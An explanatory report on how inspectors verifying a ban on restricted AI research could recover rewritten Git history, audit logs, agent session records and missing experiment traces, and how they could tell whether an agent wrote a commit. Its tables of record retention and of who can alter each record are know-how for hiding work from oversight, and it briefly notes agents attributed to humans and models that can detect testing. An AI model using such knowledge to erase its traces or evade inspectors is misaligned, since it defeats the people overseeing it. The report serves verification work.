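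Anyone who can read a repository on GitHub can open its activity view, which lists pushes, force-pushes and branch changes with the accounts responsible. Before May 2023, people had to ask GitHub's support staff for a repository's pushes, according to GitHub's *View repository pushes on the new activity view* (2023). The view can also compare the code before and after a force-push. DevClass quotes a developer who considered this dangerous because people use force-pushes to remove passwords and keys. GitHub's investigation guide recommends the view as a starting point but warns that it is less complete than an exported audit log. The guide gives no retention period for the view, so an inspector should save a copy early.

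### Finding the old commits themselves

A log entry can show that somebody replaced commit B, but the inspector also wants to read B. The server may still have it.

GitHub keeps a reference to the last commit of every pull request, under a name such as "pull/88/head". A squash merge doesn't move this reference, so the separate commits remain on the server even after somebody deletes the branch. A normal clone leaves them out, but an inspector can fetch them by the pull request's number. The thousands of commits behind Bun's squashed pull request should still be available this way. But if Maya force-pushes to her branch while the pull request is open, the reference moves to the new version.

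The server stores review comments in its database, outside the Git history. If a colleague asked "Why does the agent halve this value?" about a line that later disappeared in a squash, the comment would still show the colleague's account and the time. However, comments are easier to remove than log entries, and GitLab's permanent audit log doesn't record the deletion of comments or merge requests (GitLab's term for pull requests).

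GitLab also creates hidden references that protect some old commits from cleanup. GitLab's *Keep-around ref usage guidelines* gives two reasons for them, to preserve comments on commits and the history of automated builds. Users can't see these references or remove them individually, according to GitLab's *Stop creating keep-around refs*. An ordinary copy of the repository doesn't include them, so the inspector should ask for the server's stored files.

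GitLab's routine cleanup can delete a commit after two weeks if no reference keeps it reachable. According to GitLab's *Housekeeping*, the wait falls to 30 minutes if an administrator starts the deletion manually. Starting housekeeping manually leaves an entry in the permanent audit log, which would be worth checking for the days before an inspection.

If a project on a company's own GitLab server has forks (linked copies), GitLab may store their shared commits in a common pool, and it never deletes unreachable commits from that pool. GitLab's cleanup tool removes the hidden references, but GitLab warns that commit details and file contents cached in its database remain visible afterwards. The hidden references may become less common, since GitLab's *Keep Around Refs Working Group* lists setting a retention policy for them and removing the ones nobody needs among its future goals.

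### Builds, backups and colleagues' machines

Many laboratories run tests automatically whenever somebody pushes. The job record normally includes the commit ID, the time and the account that started the job. One such record helped date the attack on Trivy, in which the commits had false dates. GitHub keeps job logs for 90 days by default, and owners of private repositories can extend this to 400 days. Users can delete the logs, but the deletion creates an audit log entry. The logs contain only what the job printed, and GitHub destroys the temporary machines it supplies once the jobs finish.

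A release package preserves the code, or a program built from it, as it was on a particular day. It may include the commit ID but rarely shows who pushed the commit. AI laboratories seldom release their training code, so the packages they build for internal training runs would be more useful to an inspector.

Backups can preserve the server's logs and comments as well as its commits. The laboratory decides how often to make backups and when to overwrite them. A nightly backup would miss a commit that reached the server at 10 a.m. and disappeared at 4 p.m.

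Colleagues' machines may also have old commits. If a colleague fetched Maya's branch on Tuesday and she force-pushed on Wednesday, the colleague would still have Tuesday's version. Their next fetch would normally record the forced change in their local reflog, but not who made it. Rapaport and colleagues point out that few people can notice a rewrite, because they must have fetched the branch both before and after it. Many machines at a laboratory would probably have an old copy of the main branch, but perhaps only Maya's would have her working branch.

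The server received Maya's eleven-line commit on 18 March 2027. Suppose that she also replaced it with a new version that day. With the usual settings, the evidence would last until about these dates:

| Record | Does it show the account? | Usual retention | Available until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push in GitHub's cloud audit log | Yes | 7 days | 25 March 2027 |
| Unreachable commit on GitLab, with no hidden reference or shared pool | No, only author and committer | At least 2 weeks | 1 April 2027 or the next cleanup after it |
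| GitHub job log | Usually | 90 days | 16 June 2027 |
| Other entries in GitHub's cloud audit log | Yes | 180 days | 14 September 2027 |
| GitLab push event | Yes | 3 years | March 2030 |
| Saved GitLab audit event, such as a settings change | Yes | Indefinite | No fixed date |

By 1 April, the push entry would be gone from GitHub's cloud audit log, and an inspector arriving that day could read it only if the laboratory had streamed it elsewhere.

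### Public archives and their blind spots

Third parties also keep records of public repositories. GH Archive saves GitHub's stream of public events, including the account, branch and time of each push, but not the code. Software Heritage and World of Code keep copies of the code, which can remain available after the original server's data is gone. These copies include the author and committer names but not the account that pushed.

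From 2015 to 2025, GH Archive's push records listed individual commits. In 2026 GitHub's public event stream stopped including these lists, so newer records have only the branch's positions before and after each push. If somebody pushes nine commits together, the archive now has the ID of the ninth but not of the eight before it.

### Reconstructing force-pushes from a chain of pushes

In *Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?*, Mockus (2026), who also worked on the census of agent markers, combined GH Archive's push records with World of Code's commits. Mockus wanted to know whether World of Code lacks so many commits because it never collected them or because somebody had already removed them by rewriting history.

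The event stream doesn't say whether a push was forced, so Mockus tried to infer it. The method sorts the pushes to each branch by time and checks whether each push starts where the previous one ended. Mockus gives an example with three pushes:

| Push | Old position | New position | Last known position | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | A | None | The branch begins |
| Second | A | B | A | The chain continues |
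| Third | A | C | B | The chain breaks, and B counts as replaced |

The third push starts from A although the branch was last known to be at B. Mockus treats this break as a force-push and looks up B in World of Code. The method labels B "present" if World of Code has it and "rewritten" if not. It labels a missing commit "never ingested" if no such break follows it, meaning that World of Code apparently failed to collect it.

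The results cover about 1.118 billion commits that GitHub had advertised in push events:

| Label | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 596 million | 53.35% |
| Rewritten | 72 million | 6.47% |
| Never ingested | 449 million | 40.18% |

By this method, 25.47% of 78.1 million repositories had at least one force-push, and 12.85% had a rewritten commit. Mockus also reports that 8.7 million repositories had earlier commits but no visible history. That is 21% of the 40.6 million repositories with at least one present or rewritten commit.

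Mockus regards 6.47% as a minimum. A commit counts as present if World of Code copied it before somebody replaced it. Deleting a whole branch leaves no broken chain, and push events from before 2015 don't include the old position.

A more basic problem with the method is that an ordinary force-push shouldn't break the chain. When Maya force-pushes C to a branch at B, the server records B as the old position and C as the new one. The third push in the example could start from A only if something had moved the branch back to A without leaving a push event in the archive. Somebody might have deleted and recreated the branch, or the archive might have missed a push. Recognising an ordinary force-push requires checking whether B is an ancestor of C. Mockus's method therefore probably misses many real force-pushes and counts some missing records as force-pushes.

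Mockus argues that gaps in GH Archive hardly affect the count of rewritten commits because World of Code almost always has the commits in question. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that World of Code lacks nearly 47% of all advertised commits. Leaving out the 440,594 breaks that span known outages made little difference to the results, but this wouldn't remove errors caused by single missing events.

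The figure of 8.7 million repositories also needs care, because a commit counts as "visible" only if World of Code has it. Only 10.0 million repositories had any rewritten commit, so the figure would mean that about 87% of them lost their entire visible history. It seems more likely that World of Code never copied many of these repositories and that their commits are still on GitHub.

An inspector with a laboratory's push log could use the same data more reliably. The inspector could first check whether each push starts where the last one ended. A break would suggest that an entry is missing, perhaps because somebody deleted it. The inspector could then check whether each old position is an ancestor of the new one, which reveals force-pushes. This second check requires the commits as well as the log, but GitHub's push log for company-run servers makes it easier by marking force-pushes directly.

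### Why occasional copies miss so much

Mockus's rate of 25.47% is 23 times the 1.10% that Rapaport and colleagues found by comparing archived snapshots. A large gap would be normal even if both methods worked perfectly, because a log of pushes also includes commits that are added and then removed between two snapshots.

The two studies cover different repositories and periods, and some of Mockus's breaks are probably not force-pushes, so the factor of 23 doesn't measure how much the snapshots missed. Even so, the snapshot rate is a poor guide to how often people rewrite short-lived branches.

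How often an inspector needs a copy depends on how long the old commits stay on the server. If they stay for a time *d* and the inspector makes a copy at regular intervals of *T*, the chance of catching them is:

*P* = *d* / *T*, up to a maximum of 1

If an agent's commits are on the server for six hours before a squash replaces them, daily copies of the repository would catch them 25% of the time and monthly copies less than 1%, assuming the squash isn't timed to avoid the copy. Copies every six hours would catch these commits but could miss ones that disappear after ten minutes.

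To see every version that reached the server, the inspector would need a record of each push and a copy of its commits. The copies needn't take much space, because Git can reuse unchanged files. But a daily copy would be enough to check that nobody had rewritten last month's commits on the main branch, since those should stay there permanently.

### At a private laboratory

Public archives would contain no record of a laboratory's private training code. Mockus notes that GH Archive records only activity that was public when it happened. If a laboratory rewrote a repository and then published it, the archive would show only activity after publication.

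If the laboratory runs its own server, its administrators control the logs. They choose how long to keep them, and on GitHub's self-hosted version they can open the push log from the server's command line. Someone with that access could probably edit the log too. The logs would still be useful against a researcher acting alone, but much less so if the whole laboratory wanted to hide something.

Some companies don't use Git for most of their code. Google, for example, has long used an internal system called Piper, which keeps the history on central servers. An individual engineer has less opportunity to rewrite history in such a system, but engineers' machines also hold fewer full copies to compare with the central history. The inspector couldn't use reflogs or look for force-pushes, and would have to learn what the system logs and who can change those logs.

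The table shows who could probably alter or remove each record:

| Record | One researcher | The laboratory as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Reflog on the researcher's machine | Yes | Yes |
| Job logs | Perhaps, though deletion may leave an audit entry | Yes |
| Colleagues' copies | No | Mostly, if it manages their machines |
| Logs and backups on the laboratory's own server | No | Yes |
| Audit log at a cloud hosting company | No | Not directly, but it can let the entries expire |
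| Streamed copy of that log | No | Yes, if it controls the storage |
| Packages that outsiders have downloaded | No | No |
| Copies that inspectors already hold | No | No |

The table assumes that the researcher isn't an administrator. At a small company, the person who wrote the code might also run the server and the backups, and could then alter or delete most of the records in the first column.

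Removing every record at a large laboratory would normally take several people, such as the server's administrators and whoever manages the backups, and each would be a potential witness. If the push log, the job logs and a week of backups were all missing, an inspector could interview these people separately, even with no commits left to examine.

A cloud hosting company's records are harder for the laboratory to alter, but inspectors can easily miss them because of the seven-day limit. They would have to ask the company to preserve the records almost immediately, or arrange in advance to have the log sent somewhere the laboratory doesn't control. If the laboratory runs its own server, models and computers, and has released none of the code, the only copies outside its control may be those that inspectors took on earlier visits.

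## What if agent-written code is committed under a human name?

A hosting server's logs can show that Maya's account pushed the eleven lines, but they would look the same if an agent had written the code on her machine. Agent-written code usually ends up under a human name innocently, because many developers run an agent locally, where it commits under whatever name they have set up, and then open the pull request themselves.

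Whether a repository shows that an agent wrote the code depends on the agent. AIDev, the public dataset of agents' pull requests, identifies Copilot and Devin by their bot accounts, and Ghaleb found that 92.5% of Cursor's pull requests named its agent as the committer. Claude Code commits under the developer's account, so AIDev could identify its pull requests only by the text Claude Code adds. Without that text, those pull requests would have been missing from the agent group and might have been counted as human.

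Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that Claude Code's accidentally leaked source contained a mode that removed references to Claude Code from public contributions. According to Trend Micro, the mode was apparently meant to stop the AI from accidentally revealing internal information, such as model codenames, when Anthropic's staff contribute to public repositories.

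In the deliberate case, a person knows that an agent did restricted research and presents the work as their own. Suppose Maya and her colleague Ben each ask an agent to improve a learning algorithm, and each commits the result under their own name. Maya has never thought about the author field and would mention the agent if an inspector asked. Ben knows that the agreement forbids the work and tells the inspector that he did it himself. Git stores the same kinds of information for both commits. The cases differ in what Maya and Ben knew and said, which Git doesn't record.

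Some cases fall in between. A researcher might assume that the laboratory had already reported its agents' work, or might not realise that a change counted as restricted.

### 8,770 lines and a denial

The disputed pull request to open-tv, a media player, shows how little a repository can reveal about who wrote its code. The pull request added 8,770 lines and had no agent marker. The maintainer suspected that AI had written the lines, but the contributor reported using only autocompletion. Horikawa and colleagues note that more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but this adds little evidence if those users had all looked at the same public page.

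The size of the change makes heavy AI use plausible, but 8,770 lines could also come from months of private work, code copied from another project, or an ordinary conversion program. The contributor's account is imprecise. Autocompletion can supply anything from one word to a whole function, so the account could be true even if the contributor had typed only a small part of the code.

Horikawa and colleagues conclude that the available evidence doesn't settle which of the two accounts is right. The contributor's machine might hold more useful evidence, such as earlier versions of the files or transcripts of agent sessions. If the code had grown gradually over six weeks, with mistakes and corrections, that would support the contributor. If 4,000 lines had appeared in one afternoon, an examiner would want to know where they came from.

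### Who holds the other evidence?

For Maya's commit, an inspector could combine evidence from several places:

| Evidence | Who holds it | Match in time | Match in content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in her style and output | Anyone with the repository's history | It begins when she gets access to an agent | Her new commits resemble the agent's known work more than her own earlier work |
| Review discussion | The hosting server | Comments date from when she was developing the change | She or a reviewer mentions the agent's choices |
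| Agent session records | Her machine | The agent edited the file shortly before the commit | The committed lines first appear in the agent's output |
| Usage logs | The model's provider | Her account used the model shortly before the commit | Stored outputs contain the lines |
| Accounts of how she developed the code | Maya, her colleagues and their notes | The dates fit the cluster's log of training runs | The account explains the failed attempts as well as the final code |

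Maya's style and output are best compared with her own earlier work. Suppose for two years she typically wrote six-word commit messages and changed 60 lines a day, then suddenly began writing 70-word messages and changing 900 lines a day. The change would be worth asking about, though she might have moved to a new project or started translating old code. If she had used an agent throughout the two years, there might be no sudden change.

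Session records are much stronger evidence because they can link an agent to particular lines. Anthropic offers business customers a tool that does this. When a pull request merges, the tool extracts the added lines and looks for Claude Code sessions that edited the same files from 21 days before the merge to 2 days after. It compares the lines with Claude's output, ignoring spacing and capitalization. It leaves out very short lines and auto-generated files, and it doesn't credit Claude with code that a developer has rewritten by more than 20%.

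An inspector would also need to check the order of events. A session that began after the commit can't have produced it. Even if the session began earlier, Maya might have written the eleven lines herself and then asked the agent to check them, in which case the transcript would contain an exact match even though the agent wasn't the author.

Failing to find a match would be weaker evidence than finding one. Anthropic describes its tool's figures as a deliberate underestimate. The tool doesn't cover repositories on a company's own GitHub server, or organisations that have arranged for Anthropic not to retain their data. Either exclusion could easily apply to a laboratory.

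The records may also have been deleted. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code keeps transcripts on the user's machine for 30 days by default, and Anthropic normally keeps business customers' data for the same period. If an agent wrote Maya's change on 17 March 2027, both copies could be gone around 16 April. However, Anthropic says that recent versions of Claude Code keep desktop app transcripts by default, however old they are, and Anthropic may keep sessions flagged for policy violations for up to two years. A leading laboratory mostly uses its own models, though, and when it does, it is also the provider and controls both sets of records.

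An interview can help when the repository evidence is incomplete. Scher points out that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, which often creates a paper trail. Maya could show the inspector her notes and explain why the first three attempts failed. The interview wouldn't be conclusive, because she could study an agent's code and learn to explain it, and she might forget the details of her own code after six months.

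### Combining two clues

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine such evidence. The inspector starts with the odds that an agent wrote a commit, then multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each clue. The ratio is how often the clue appears in agents' commits divided by how often it appears in people's:

*Posterior odds* = *prior odds* × *LR*₁ × *LR*₂

This works only if the second ratio is for commits that have the first clue. You can use the second clue's overall ratio if the two clues are independent both among agents' commits and among people's commits.

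Suppose an inspector examines 4,000 unmarked commits, of which agents wrote 10%. The prior odds that an agent wrote a given commit are 1 to 9. The first clue is a flag from a style detector that flags 50% of agents' commits and 6.25% of people's, for a likelihood ratio of 8. These rates are slightly rounded from those of the best detector on the full dataset of Horikawa and colleagues. The second clue is that a commit is unusually large for its author. Assume this is true of 40% of agents' commits and 8% of people's, for a ratio of 5.

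If the clues are independent, the posterior odds are 40 to 9, or a probability of 82%. But style detectors rely heavily on size, so a large commit is more likely to trigger a flag whoever wrote it. Suppose that among the flagged commits, 60% of agents' and 40% of people's are unusually large. The second clue's ratio is then only 1.5:

| Commits | By agents | By people | Agent share |
|---|---|---|---|
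| All unmarked commits | 400 | 3,600 | 10% |
| Flagged for style | 200 | 225 | 47% |
| Flagged and unusually large, if the clues are independent | 80 | 18 | 82% |
| Flagged and unusually large, if the clues overlap | 120 | 90 | 57% |

An inspector who wrongly assumed the clues were independent would expect 18% of accusations based on both to be false, when in fact 43% would be. The overlap in this example is invented, but the problem also occurs in practice. When Horikawa and colleagues compared Claude Code's commits with human ones of similar size, most of the detector's advantage disappeared.

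The probability that an agent wrote a given unmarked commit also depends on the share of all unmarked commits that agents write. With the overlapping clues, it would be 92% if that share were half, but only 11% if it were 1%.

These figures don't measure the probability that somebody lied. Suppose nine in ten of the agents' unmarked commits are innocent, and the two clues are equally common in innocent and deliberate cases. The 57% chance that an agent wrote the commit then implies only about a 6% chance of deliberate concealment.

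A session record could change the first probability substantially. Suppose that the committed lines appear first in an agent's output for 60% of the agent-written commits that remain, and for 0.1% of the human-written ones. Finding such a match then has a likelihood ratio of 600 and raises the probability of agent authorship from 57% to about 99.9%. A matching log from the provider would add little about who wrote the code, because it describes the same session. It would mainly help show that nobody had altered the transcript.

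### Is concealment too risky to attempt?

One view is that few people would take the risk. Scher notes that penalties could include prison, and estimates informally that making frontier AI research illegal would cut effort on it to 1–10% of its previous level. He calls this figure speculative. Whistleblowers could add to the risk. He cites a US programme that gives people who report financial misconduct 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

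Ben would have particular reason to worry if he acted alone. His account of the work would have to agree with records on his own machine, the hosting server and the computing cluster. He probably couldn't change most of those records, and he might not know which ones existed.

The opposing view is that a whole organisation could make its commits, session logs and interviews agree. Ten records controlled by one organisation are not independent, so their agreement may be little better evidence than a single statement from that organisation. Scher discusses having at least five employees from different divisions sign statements that no restricted research is under way, but says this would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

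An organisation would still need people to keep the secret. If 20 people knew about it and each independently had a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 64%. With only four people, it would be 19%. These numbers are only illustrative, since fear or loyalty could keep a whole team quiet. But agents could make concealment easier by reducing the number of people a research project needs.

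Concealment therefore looks much riskier for a lone researcher than for a small, determined group that controls the laboratory's systems. Against such a group, inspectors would need evidence that the group doesn't control. Scher suggests comparing records with an organisation's products, and testing its models for improvements that its permitted work can't explain. An unexplained improvement would justify further investigation, but it wouldn't show who wrote a particular commit.

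### False accusations and a fair standard of proof

Open-source maintainers can act on suspicion because wrongly closing a pull request frustrates the contributor but usually doesn't end their career. Brethorst (2025), writing for the Open Transit Software Foundation, says that the project may close any pull request that "looks or feels" AI-generated, without debating whether it was. Contributors must also be able to explain all their code.

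The appropriate standard depends on the harm that each kind of mistake would cause. If *F* is the harm from acting against an innocent person and *M* is the harm from failing to act against a guilty one, acting does less expected harm when the probability of guilt, *p*, satisfies:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a wrongful penalty is nine times as bad as a missed violation, a penalty is justified only when the probability of a violation is above 90%. The threshold rises to 99% if a wrongful penalty is 99 times as bad. Asking for a session log does much less harm. If an unnecessary request is a quarter as bad as a missed violation, a probability above 20% justifies asking.

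Inspectors could ask the laboratory to pause a suspicious project while they collect records. This would limit the harm from a missed violation without requiring them to decide who was guilty. So even if restricted research could cause human extinction, which would make *M* enormous, inspectors would have a way to reduce the danger other than punishing people on weak evidence.

A style score should therefore be enough to justify questions but never a penalty. Some people write long commit messages, and others write their own code but ask AI to polish the description. Both groups would be more likely than their colleagues to be suspected, and checking the same habit repeatedly wouldn't strengthen the evidence.

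Before penalising a person for deliberate concealment, inspectors should have to prove that an agent did the work, that the work was restricted, and that the person knowingly misrepresented it. Some of the evidence, such as a session transcript, should link the agent to the particular change. The person should see the evidence and have a chance to answer it, preferably before records that might support their account expire. If a tool's default settings deleted a transcript, its absence shouldn't count against the person.

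Independent oversight would also matter, because a government could use an accusation to damage a rival's laboratory. Scher warns that governments could misuse verification for political repression and that badly implemented restrictions could harm permitted research. He suggests that a researcher's home country might oversee interviews and that an international judge appointed with the host country's consent could approve searches.

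An agreement could apply a different rule to the laboratory. If the laboratory had promised to keep session records for two years but deleted them after 30 days, inspectors could penalise it for breaking that promise without proving who wrote the eleven lines.

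## Which research work never enters version control?

A laboratory can promise to keep its agents' session records, but much research work leaves no formal record. Git stores only what somebody commits, and code can run without being committed.

### From a hunch to eleven lines

Suppose that Maya's eleven lines began as a hunch that a few odd batches of data were making training unstable. She discussed it with a language model, read two papers and wrote a short script to plot the size of each update. In a notebook, she tried three fixes. She then launched 40 short training runs of the best one with different settings, and 34 of them crashed or gave worse results. Her work would typically leave these traces:

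| Step | Where a trace might remain | Usually in Git? |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion with a model | Chat history | No |
| Reading | Notes or browser history | No |
| Throwaway plotting script | Her machine, until she deletes it | No |
| Notebook with three fixes | The notebook file | Sometimes, in its final form |
| Settings for the 40 runs | Job logs or an experiment tracker | Only if she saved them in a file |
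| The 34 failed runs | The same logs | Rarely |
| Choice of training data | A selection script and a storage folder | The script sometimes, the data rarely |
| Trained weights | A storage folder | No, because they are too large |
| Graphs and analysis | Slides or the experiment tracker | Sometimes |
| Decision to continue | Meeting notes or messages | No |
| The eleven lines | The repository | Yes |

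Settings are easy to lose because researchers often type them on the command line. If Maya starts a run with "train.py --limit 0.3", the Git repository may contain train.py but not the 0.3. Anyone who reruns the committed code without that number could get a different result.

### Edits and notebooks without a history

Even in ordinary programming, many changes never reach Git. *Observing Fine-Grained Changes in Jupyter Notebooks During Development Time* (Titov, Grotov and colleagues, 2025) cites a study from more than ten years ago in which Negara and colleagues recorded programmers' edits as they worked. They found that 37% of the changes never reached the project's repository.

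More work is probably lost in notebooks. A notebook is a file of code cells that a researcher can run one at a time, with the results below each cell. Titov and colleagues built a plugin that logs every run, then gave data-analysis and machine-learning tasks to 11 students and 9 professionals. In more than 100 hours of work, the participants created 2,655 cells and ran cells 9,207 times, about 3.5 runs per cell. If they had committed only their finished notebooks, Git would have none of the earlier versions.

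Versions of a committed notebook are also hard to compare. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (2025) explains that a notebook file stores text, images and results alongside the code, so Git's usual comparison doesn't separate code changes from other changes. An inspector may need a special tool to find a few changed lines of code among hundreds of lines of new output.

### Papers without code

Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, measured how often papers from five leading machine learning and computer vision conferences come with code. A program extracted the web addresses from each paper, a language model picked the most likely code repository, and the program tried to download it. The model then judged what the repository contained. The researchers tuned the model's instructions until its answers matched a person's on 100 papers, but they say it still slightly overcounts.

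In 2025, about 39% of the 18,029 accepted papers had public training code. At the four conferences held in both 2024 and 2025, the share fell from 45% to 40%. About a fifth of the repositories downloaded for 2025 contained neither training nor test code, and some had only a short description file.

The measured share of papers with code depends heavily on where researchers look for links. *Paper2Code* (2025) checked only the abstracts of 2024 papers from three of these conferences and found code for 19.5%. Hicsonmez and colleagues searched full papers from the same three conferences and found training or test code for about 49%. Research materials are often missing in other fields too. *System Log Parsing with Large Language Models* (2025), a review of methods for analysing computer logs, found no reproducible materials for 45% of the papers it reviewed. It cites a study that found none for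 about 59% of 750 machine-learning papers from security conferences.

Public code may still fail to reproduce a paper's results. *ReproRepo* (2026) collected 7,553 reproducibility problems reported on GitHub. The reports concerned 1,149 of 12,686 papers with public repositories, or 9%. The true share of papers with problems is probably higher, because people may not have tried to reproduce many of the others.

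All these figures describe what researchers released. A company can publish nothing and still have a complete internal history, so the figures don't show how much is missing from a private laboratory's repositories.

### One commit for hundreds of trials

Agents make it easy to try ideas and discard them. An agent can write a script, run it, read the result and delete the script within minutes, often on a temporary machine.

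Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on the training code of a small language model for two days, during which it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements (Kahn, *'The Karpathy Loop'*, 2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how his system, autoresearch, handles each change: the agent commits it if the model's score improves and rolls it back otherwise. If each of the 20 improvements got one commit, the final branch would show less than 3% of the experiments.

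How much an inspector could recover depends on when the agent commits. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), an agent tested about 100 ideas for an image-recognition model in about 150 training jobs over ten weeks. It made one commit for each idea that worked and undid the others without committing them, so the failures never entered Git. The failed ideas survive in a separate research log, where the agent recorded its reason for each experiment, the exact change and the result.

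In other systems, the agent commits first and then runs the experiment. The agent in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), a medical AI paper, has instructions to reset the branch after a worse result, delete that run's saved models, and keep the table of results out of Git. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) uses a similar loop but has the agent log each result before deciding whether to reset, so an interruption can't erase the record. In both systems, an inspector who reached the machine soon enough could probably find the rejected commits through the reflog.

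Whether failed attempts stay in version control depends on how the research system is designed. The agent in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) works on a branch that only grows, so every attempt stays there, including those that crashed. Each commit includes the training script and its measurements. The fitted models stay outside Git, and each run overwrites the previous model, but rerunning an old commit recreates its model. *Athanor* (2026) instead has the software around the agents keep a shared record of their requests, saved models, measurements and notes. An inspector at a laboratory using such a system would learn much more from that record than from Git.

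### Two papers written by agents

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers, mainly because of poor experimental choices and unsupported conclusions.

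The agents left a fairly good record of their final results. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agent provided code for every result in its paper and a single script to reproduce them all, though the repository was a sprawling set of folders. Such a script would help an inspector, but it wouldn't necessarily include the ideas the agent dropped.

The logs show more of those decisions. One agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. It got some positive results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the goal was unattainable. An inspector trying to find out who chose the research step would learn more from these logs than from the reproduction script.

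Kirgis and colleagues released the agents' repositories and logs, but they withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for one of the two questions because the original researchers hadn't yet published their own work. A record can therefore be missing for an ordinary reason even when a team wants outsiders to check its work.

### Research on eight chips

Computing records won't necessarily fill the gaps in Git. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to estimate how much computation the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. About half needed less than eight H100 chips, the figure Scher cites. Nine of the 36 used a negligible amount of computation, typically because they performed the same mathematics more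 efficiently and could be tested without a large training run.

One of the 36 is the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Its original experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, on hardware with less than a tenth of the capacity of one H100. Monitoring under the draft treaty would start at training runs of 10²² operations, 250 times that total.

Barnett counted only published experiments, so the real totals were higher. For example, *Scale-invariant Attention* (2025) estimates that its setup work and its preliminary and failed experiments together used about as much compute as the results it reported.

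The estimate also describes past research, and the hardware capacity required for new innovations has roughly doubled each year. If that continued, the median would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers still need to test them at larger scale before relying on them.

Small experiments can still be hard to notice. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent used about 2,400 chip-hours in ten weeks, an average of fewer than two chips at a time. At a laboratory with 100,000 chips, using eight of them for a day would take up 0.008% of that day's capacity. The cluster's log might list that work only as an interactive session under Maya's name. If she deleted the script afterwards, the repository would contain nothing and the computing record would show only that she had used some chips.

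The research is harder to hide once the laboratory uses the result. A new training method can improve a large model only if the code for that training run includes it. Scher therefore suggests reviewing the code for training runs on monitored clusters for new methods, including any researched elsewhere. Such a review could find Maya's eleven lines even with no record of the 40 runs, but it wouldn't show whether she or an agent had discovered the method.

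### Working backwards from a result

To find missing work, an inspector can start with a trained model, an internal report or a paper and look for the code and data that produced it. The most useful gaps are specific enough to ask about:

| Gap | Common harmless reason | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| A result with no code that could have produced it | The code is in another repository or a notebook | The code, job log and settings for that run |
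| Finished code that appears in one commit | A squash merge, code copied from another project, or a long session before the first commit | Earlier branches, drafts or session logs |
| Settings that refer to missing files | Large or private files stored outside Git | The storage folder and its access log |
| A model that is better than its recorded training explains | Poor predictions of what the training would achieve | The full training record and a repeat of the tests |

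Released code can't always produce the reported result. Hicsonmez and colleagues say that researchers sometimes get better scores by combining several models' answers, a step that may be missing from the public code. An inspector who reran only that code would then get a lower score.

Missing files are often easier to spot because the program stops with an error. The log-parsing review found that the public code for LogGenius, one of the systems it examined, repeatedly failed because files and folders were missing. At a laboratory, a setting such as "data/filtered_v7" would suggest six earlier versions of the data, and the inspector could ask what changed between them.

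Training logs can reveal missing data even when every file seems to be present. Hicsonmez and colleagues recommend comparing the number of passes through the data with the number of training steps and the batch size. If *B* is the number of examples in a batch, *S* the number of steps and *E* the number of passes, the dataset should contain about:

*N* = *BS* / *E*

For example, a training run of 10,000 steps with 256 examples each uses 2.56 million examples. If the report lists four passes over the data, there should be 640,000 different examples. If the folder has only 500,000, the inspector should ask about the other 140,000, though the report might just give the wrong number of passes.

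An unexpectedly capable model is weaker evidence because, as Scher notes, researchers can't reliably predict how changes in training will affect a model's abilities, and some models can tell when they are being tested.

### What a gap proves

A confirmed gap shows only that the repository is an incomplete record of the work, not that an agent did the missing part, that the research was restricted or that anyone meant to hide it. People delete failed experiments to save space, leave private data out of Git and forget to save settings. Hicsonmez and colleagues say code usually goes unpublished because nobody has time to tidy it, the person who wrote it has left, or a company wants to protect its work. They don't consider the first two good excuses, but neither suggests deception.

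A gap, like rewritten history, means little if it is just as common in the laboratory's permitted projects. If almost every project keeps its failed runs and only the work on learning algorithms doesn't, the inspector has much more reason to ask why.

Run numbers can help locate missing work. Maya's commit message mentions run 412, so if the tracker numbers runs in order, it should have assigned 411 numbers before that one. Suppose runs 371 to 398 are missing. Maya may have deleted 28 crashed runs to tidy the list, and the cluster's log could show whether they stopped after a few seconds or ran all night.

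## What would records made at commit time add?

A laboratory could record who or what made each edit to its code when the edit happens, just as a tracker numbers each training run when it starts. Horikawa and colleagues urge the companies that build coding agents to record this, because no detector can recover a marker that somebody has removed. An inspector could then look up who or what wrote Maya's eleven lines instead of judging by her writing style or working hours.

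### How Git AI follows a line of code

Git AI is an open-source Git extension that keeps such records. It began when a developer wanted to know how much of his code came from agents. Cursor and Claude Code counted the lines they had inserted, but their totals were never close to the number of lines GitHub showed him adding.

Git AI doesn't try to recognise agents' code. Instead, it sets up each agent to report its own edits. Suppose that Maya and an agent work on the same file:

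| Event | What Git AI does |
|---|---|
| Maya adds a comment on line 30 | Nothing yet |
| The agent is about to edit the file | Saves a checkpoint and counts every change since the last one as a person's |
| The agent writes lines 31–41 | Saves another checkpoint and counts these changes as the agent's |
| Maya rewrites line 35 | Nothing yet |
| Maya commits | Lists lines 31–34 and 36–41 as the agent's, with an ID for the conversation that produced them |

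The checkpoints stay on Maya's machine. Git AI attaches the final list to the commit as a Git note, which is text that Git stores separately from the commit it describes.

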